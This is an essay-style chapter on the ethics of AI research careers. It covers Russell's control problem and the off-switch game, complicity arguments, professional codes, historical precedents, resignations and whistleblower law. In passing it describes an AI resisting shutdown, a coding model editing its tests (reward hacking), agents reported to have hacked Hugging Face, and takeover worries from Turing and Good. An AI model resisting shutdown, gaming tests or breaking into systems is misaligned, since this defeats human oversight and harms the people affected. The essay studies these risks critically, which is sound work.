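- **What will I work on in the first year, and who can move me to something else?** 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try other roles instead. If the manager describes only projects that improve the product, the job may be capabilities work under another name.
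- **How much computing power did the team ask for last quarter, and how much did it get?** The Superalignment team's experience shows why a promise about the future is not enough.
- **When did the safety team last try to delay a release, and who made the decision?** A good answer would include the team's reason and what changed as a result. If the team has never tried, it is worth asking why.
- **Who decides whether I can publish a result that makes the company look bad?** The applicant should also ask how long approval usually takes, and which methods they could use again in another job.
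- **Which outside organisations may I talk to, about what, and on which apps?** After the OpenAI dismissals, an applicant should get the answer in writing and ask whether the company can inspect personal phones.
- **What may I say after I leave?** The applicant should read every confidentiality and non-disparagement clause before accepting, including any document that the company will present on the last day.
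- **What would I lose if I resigned after a year?** This includes shares that have not yet become the employee's own, any bonus they would have to repay, and any right the company has to cancel or buy back shares they have already earned.

The applicant should ask two or three former team members the same questions, since people who lost confidence in the company are less likely to still work there.

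## What do researchers owe others if their work on AI succeeds?

An employment contract may not cover what a researcher owes to people outside the company who will live with the results of her work. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell traces his interest in this problem to David Lodge's campus novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and the question confuses them. Russell realised that he could ask the leading figures in AI what would happen if they succeeded.

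Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" They raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalls that the picture looked fairly balanced in 1994, with enormous possible benefits on one side and mass unemployment and the problem of control on the other. By 2013 he thought the question might be the most important one facing humanity, and he put it to other researchers at a large AI conference. Russell begins his slides, *The Future of AI*, by asking why anyone does AI.

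### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he offered no remedy.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how people might lose control of machines. He argued that a machine can produce things its maker did not put into it. For example, some checkers programs learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. Wiener also thought that people could lose control of a machine simply because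 it acts too fast for them to understand what it is doing and correct it in time. If a program runs a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine that is too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also argued that science develops so slowly compared with a human life that researchers see only a small part of what their work will lead to, and have to keep checking whether it still serves the ends they care about. He admitted that this is difficult and can only partly succeed, but he called it naive to assume that people are always better off for using new powers sooner.

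In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

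James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote that sentence often leave out the condition. Barrat also found a short autobiography from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction". By then, Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

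### Why better machines can be more dangerous

Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the danger comes from how the field has defined its goal. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works in chess, where the rules define winning exactly. Outside such artificial settings, he sees very little chance that anyone can write down everything people care about.

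A weak machine with a faulty objective does little damage because it has few ways to pursue that objective. If Wiener's factory program can only change the speed of the conveyor belt, the worst result is a warehouse full of bottles. A program with the same objective that could also borrow money and sign contracts might ruin the owner within a week. An even more capable program could work out that it will make no more bottles once somebody switches it off, and take steps to prevent that. None of these programs needs malice or consciousness to do damage. The more capable ones are better at finding actions that raise their score, including actions that damage things the objective leaves out.

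Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and should learn about them from what people choose, say and do. He and his colleagues describe this mathematically as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both act to maximise the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simple case. Let *U* be the value to a person of an action the machine could take. The machine has only a probability distribution over *U*. If it takes the action, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the person decide, and she approves only when *U* is positive, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than either of the others.

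Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to sell its owner's old car. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the sale is worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20, because the car was her father's. Selling without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, since she would refuse if the car mattered that much to her. The robot therefore has a reason to let her stop it.

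This reason to ask gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the sale is worth 10, selling without asking is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. If the owner decides wrongly a tenth of the time, asking is worth only 0.9 × 9.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 8.9, so the robot would sell the car without asking. It would ask only if she made mistakes less than about 2 per cent of the time. A machine that was confident and wrong would be as hard to stop as one with a fixed objective, so the proposal depends on giving machines the right amount of uncertainty. Russell lists other open problems, including how a machine should weigh the interests of many people and how it should treat preferences that change.

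The companies have not adopted his design. In 2022 Russell expected the field to move away from its reliance on deep learning over the coming decade, but the leading companies have so far kept building larger language models. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, accepts that these models do not optimise a fixed objective, but he thinks a system that learns to imitate people, who have goals, will probably acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. That behaviour could also come from a model continuing the kind of conversation it had read, so it is weak evidence of a goal. The reward hacking described earlier, in which a programming model edits the tests it is supposed to pass, supports his original argument better.

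### The argument from contribution

A researcher who finds Russell persuasive also has to think about her own part in building the machines he warns against. Wiener had the same worry in the 1940s. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he described the moral position of people who had contributed to the new science as "to say the least, not very comfortable". One way to write out the worry as an argument is:

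1. A researcher at a frontier AI company knowingly contributes to a project that aims to build AI more capable than people.
2. If the project succeeds, it could do grave harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
3. The researcher could act otherwise without an unreasonable sacrifice.
4. Anyone who knowingly contributes to such a project, and could act otherwise, shares responsibility for the harm and owes it to the people at risk to help reduce it.
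5. So the researcher shares responsibility for the harm and owes it to those people to help reduce it.

This conclusion does not require her to resign, because she might reduce the risk more by moving to a safety team, reporting a fault or persuading colleagues to delay a release. The third premise is true of an engineer with savings and several job offers, but may be false of one whose right to stay in the country depends on her employer.

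Researchers could once easily deny the first premise by saying they had never thought about success, but this is harder in 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that current models are not an extinction threat and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

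### "My contribution is tiny"

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and most of them could leave without anyone outside noticing. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover answered the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. If each bandit's contribution counted as nothing, nobody would have done anything wrong in the second raid.

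A researcher who raised the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million would cause 80 deaths on average, since there are about 8 billion people. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the same multiplication applies to small contributions to safety or medicine. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether her work is wrong, but it does show that the effect's small size is not a reason to ignore it.

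Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people can share responsibility even if they make no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that removing one crew would have changed almost nothing. In his view, each airman is accountable because he intentionally took part in what the group did. The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher who is proud that she helped build a model, since it is hard to claim a share of the achievement and none of the harm. But the argument needs a limit, because the person who cleans the office also helps the company function. A reasonable limit is to hold people more responsible the better they understand the project and the more directly their work advances it, so a pre-training researcher would be much more responsible than a cleaner.

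### "Somebody else would do it"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks did much to make modern AI possible, told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams discussed the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. George, a chemist who needs a job, has the chance of one in chemical and biological weapons research, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. A person who cares only about results seems bound to tell George to accept. Williams thinks this ignores the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to those of others, and how acting against his deepest commitments would damage George.

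Derek Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) does not rely on George's feelings. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say he would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for his death. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

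Being easy to replace still matters because it reduces the harm a researcher causes by joining, as the earlier figures on rival job applicants showed. But it also limits how she can behave afterwards. If she took the job to keep it from someone less careful, that reason holds only while she acts differently from that person, and it no longer holds if she never objects to anything.

Companies use the excuse too. In the thread announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but believes nobody else will act responsibly, so it must build the technology first. Even if each company is right about its competitors, together they produce the race that Good feared. One resignation cannot stop that race, and one company slowing down may not stop it either, which is a good argument for agreements that bind several companies.

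### "Companies and governments are responsible"

An engineer can reasonably say that executives decide what to build, governments decide what to allow, and she has neither power. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of programming errors, missing safeguards and poor responses to complaints.

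An engineer and her company can both be responsible for the same act, but the objection treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between them. If a manager orders an engineer to hide a fault and she does so, both are responsible. Companies and governments also depend on staff to tell them what is happening, since a regulator, for example, cannot act on a dangerous test result that nobody has reported.

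Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) offers a better way to think about the responsibility of ordinary members of large systems. Young thinks that people whose actions help to produce an injustice share a responsibility to work with others to change it. This includes people who buy clothes made in sweatshops, although she does not blame each shopper for the conditions. How much people should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together.

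The objection is partly right, because engineers have no mandate to decide for everyone. Coxon made the same complaint about executives when he called entering the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". An engineer who secretly sabotaged a training run because she thought it too dangerous would also be deciding for everyone. An engineer's clearest duty is to make sure that people with the authority to decide know what she knows.

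### "The harm is speculative and the benefits are large"

Russell imagines general-purpose AI raising everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, which would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, he puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion.

Forecasts about AI also have a poor record. Irving John Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a personal judgement.

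Uncertainty about the risks is a poor reason to carry on as before, though, because the benefits are speculative too. Russell's figures offer one way to compare the two. At a 5 per cent discount rate, delaying the benefits by a year reduces their value by just under 5 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys all the benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile provided researchers can use it to reduce that chance to about 5.5 per cent, since 0.945 / 1.05 = 0.9. This calculation counts only lost income. Including the deaths in a catastrophe would strengthen the case for delay, while including the patients whom AI might have cured that year would weaken it. If a year's delay would hardly change the risk, the objection holds.

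A total also doesn't show who gains and who takes the risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this condition, because most people endangered by cars also use roads. AI could meet it if its benefits reach almost everyone. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard those benefits. A farmer with no share in them would then face the same risk of extinction as the shareholders.

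Russell also wants to put the burden of proof on developers. In his 2024 talk he proposed "red lines", such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. A developer would have to show in advance that its system will not cross them, much as aircraft makers and drug companies have to show that their products are safe. No company could give such proof for a large language model in 2024. He regards this as a problem with the technology the companies chose rather than with the rule.

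### What professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018. It covers students as well as working professionals. Under Principle 1.2, they should avoid harm and report any signs that a system might cause it. If leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary, but only after careful thought, because a mistaken report can also do harm. Under Principle 2.5, they should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should reassess it frequently or not deploy it.

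The code also includes a duty to keep secrets. Principle 1.7 makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but allows disclosure only to "appropriate authorities". It does not list those authorities, so it offers little guidance to a researcher who wants to speak to an outside evaluator. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a shorter code, in which members commit to putting public safety first and promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public.

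Neither code has much force. A civil engineer in the United States can lose the licence needed to approve a bridge design, but a machine learning engineer needs no licence. The ACM can at most expel a member, and many people who train frontier models have never joined. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM code affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants who had first received the code made much the same choices as those who had not. A code is probably more useful to somebody who has already decided to object, because she can point out that her profession expects her to.

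### What scientists did in earlier cases

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building one. His departure did not delay the bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first publishing terms of surrender and giving Japan the chance to accept them. The petition apparently did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Rotblat had more effect later by helping to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

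After World War II, an engineer working on guided missiles asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper. Wiener declined and published his letter of refusal in *The Atlantic* in January 1947. He probably did not slow missile development, since others could find the paper elsewhere, but he used the attention to warn the public about automation.

Molecular biologists were more successful at changing what their whole field did. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, attended a course where she described his group's plan to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching the course, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines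 genes from different organisms.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to continue recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health used these ideas in its 1976 guidelines for the research it funded. Critics point out that the scientists mostly regulated themselves, and that the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

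AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017 and produced a list of principles. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. No guidelines or funding rules backed it, and the companies went on to compete. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the biologists at the 1975 meeting worked for public institutions and could speak freely, which was already much less true of scientists by the time he wrote. This partly explains why the two meetings turned out differently. The biologists also had a precaution they could specify and test, the weakened bacteria. AI safety researchers do not yet have anything comparable for a superintelligent system.

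### Resignations and open letters

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after about ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His resignation gave the subject a respectability it had lacked, but there is no sign that it changed what Google built. Few people could copy him, because reporters listened to him on account of his 50 years of research.

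Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He could therefore say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His post drew more than 125 million views.

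Coxon worried about what Anthropic might do as the pressure grew, but he did not claim to have uncovered wrongdoing and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* quotes a reader who complained that he had offered no solutions. This is unfair, since he called for companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though he had no detailed plan for either. Hubinger shares much of his fear and has stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment. The argument from contribution permits either choice, provided that Hubinger's work really reduces the risk and that Coxon's departure did more than keep him personally blameless.

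In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Russell, but most of them did not work at the companies the letter was about. No leading company announced that it would comply.

KJZZ reports that over a thousand staff members of top AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The letter called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had coined the term "pacing". On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which is a real concession but not a commitment to slow down. He said this two months after the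 letter and four days after Coxon's resignation, while lawmakers were paying close attention, so nobody can say how much the letter achieved.

The signatures were also useful because an employee who privately thinks development is too fast may assume she is alone, and a thousand names show her that she is not. But signing doesn't commit anyone to act, whereas the OpenAI staff who brought Altman back in 2023 had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

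### What whistleblower law protects

Someone who reports a danger may break a confidentiality agreement and lose her job. Three laws give some protection to people at AI companies who report dangers.

| Law | Who can use it | What the report must concern | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
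| The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, contractors, trainees and job applicants, among others | A breach of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a regulator; the public in some cases |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998 | Workers, including agency staff and some trainees | Danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a cover-up, among others | The employer or an approved regulator; the press under stricter conditions |

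In each case the person needs reasonable grounds for her belief but does not have to be right. California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously and tell them each month what the company is doing about those concerns.

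The Californian protection is narrow. A pre-training researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify, because assessing risk was not his job. The act also does not protect a safety researcher who takes a concern to a journalist or to a non-profit such as METR. A general Californian law protects all employees who report suspected crimes or breaches of regulations to the government, but much of what worries AI researchers, such as a company moving too fast, is legal.

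European law is more permissive about going public, allowing it if a regulator has failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected breach of the law. Anyone thinking of reporting should therefore speak to a lawyer before copying a document or contacting a journalist. That lawyer should be her own, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

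### What different people can do

Under Young's four factors, a student, an employee and a research leader have very different responsibilities. A student has almost no power over frontier AI, but she can change her plans much more easily now than later. It is reasonable to expect her to read the main arguments before she specialises, including those she finds annoying, and to ask what would happen if each project worked. If a project could do harm, she can tell her supervisor or ask somebody in another group. Mertz started the discussion that led to Asilomar just by describing her group's plan to people who knew more about tumour viruses. A student does not have to give up computer science, or turn down every job that might indirectly help AI companies.

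An employee knows things that outsiders don't, and can be asked to use that knowledge. If a monitoring system fails, she should report it in writing to someone who can fix it and ask for an answer by a certain date. If nothing happens, she can go to the board or a regulator, preferably with colleagues, since ten people are harder for a company to dismiss than one. She can refuse a particular task, such as removing a safeguard to meet a deadline, without resigning. Before she receives her first shares, it also helps to write down what would make her leave and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. Someone with dependants and no savings may have to do less, but she still should not help mislead the people checking a system's safety.

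It is reasonable to ask much more of research leaders, because they can change the project itself. They decide how much computing power the safety team gets and whether an evaluation can delay a release, and they can let staff speak to outside evaluators without fear of losing their jobs. A leader who says competition prevents her company from slowing down can state publicly what agreement she would accept, how outsiders could check that everyone was keeping it, and which laws she would support to enforce it. If she believes, as Hubinger does, that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, she owes the public an account of what her company will do if it can build superintelligence before anyone has such a plan.
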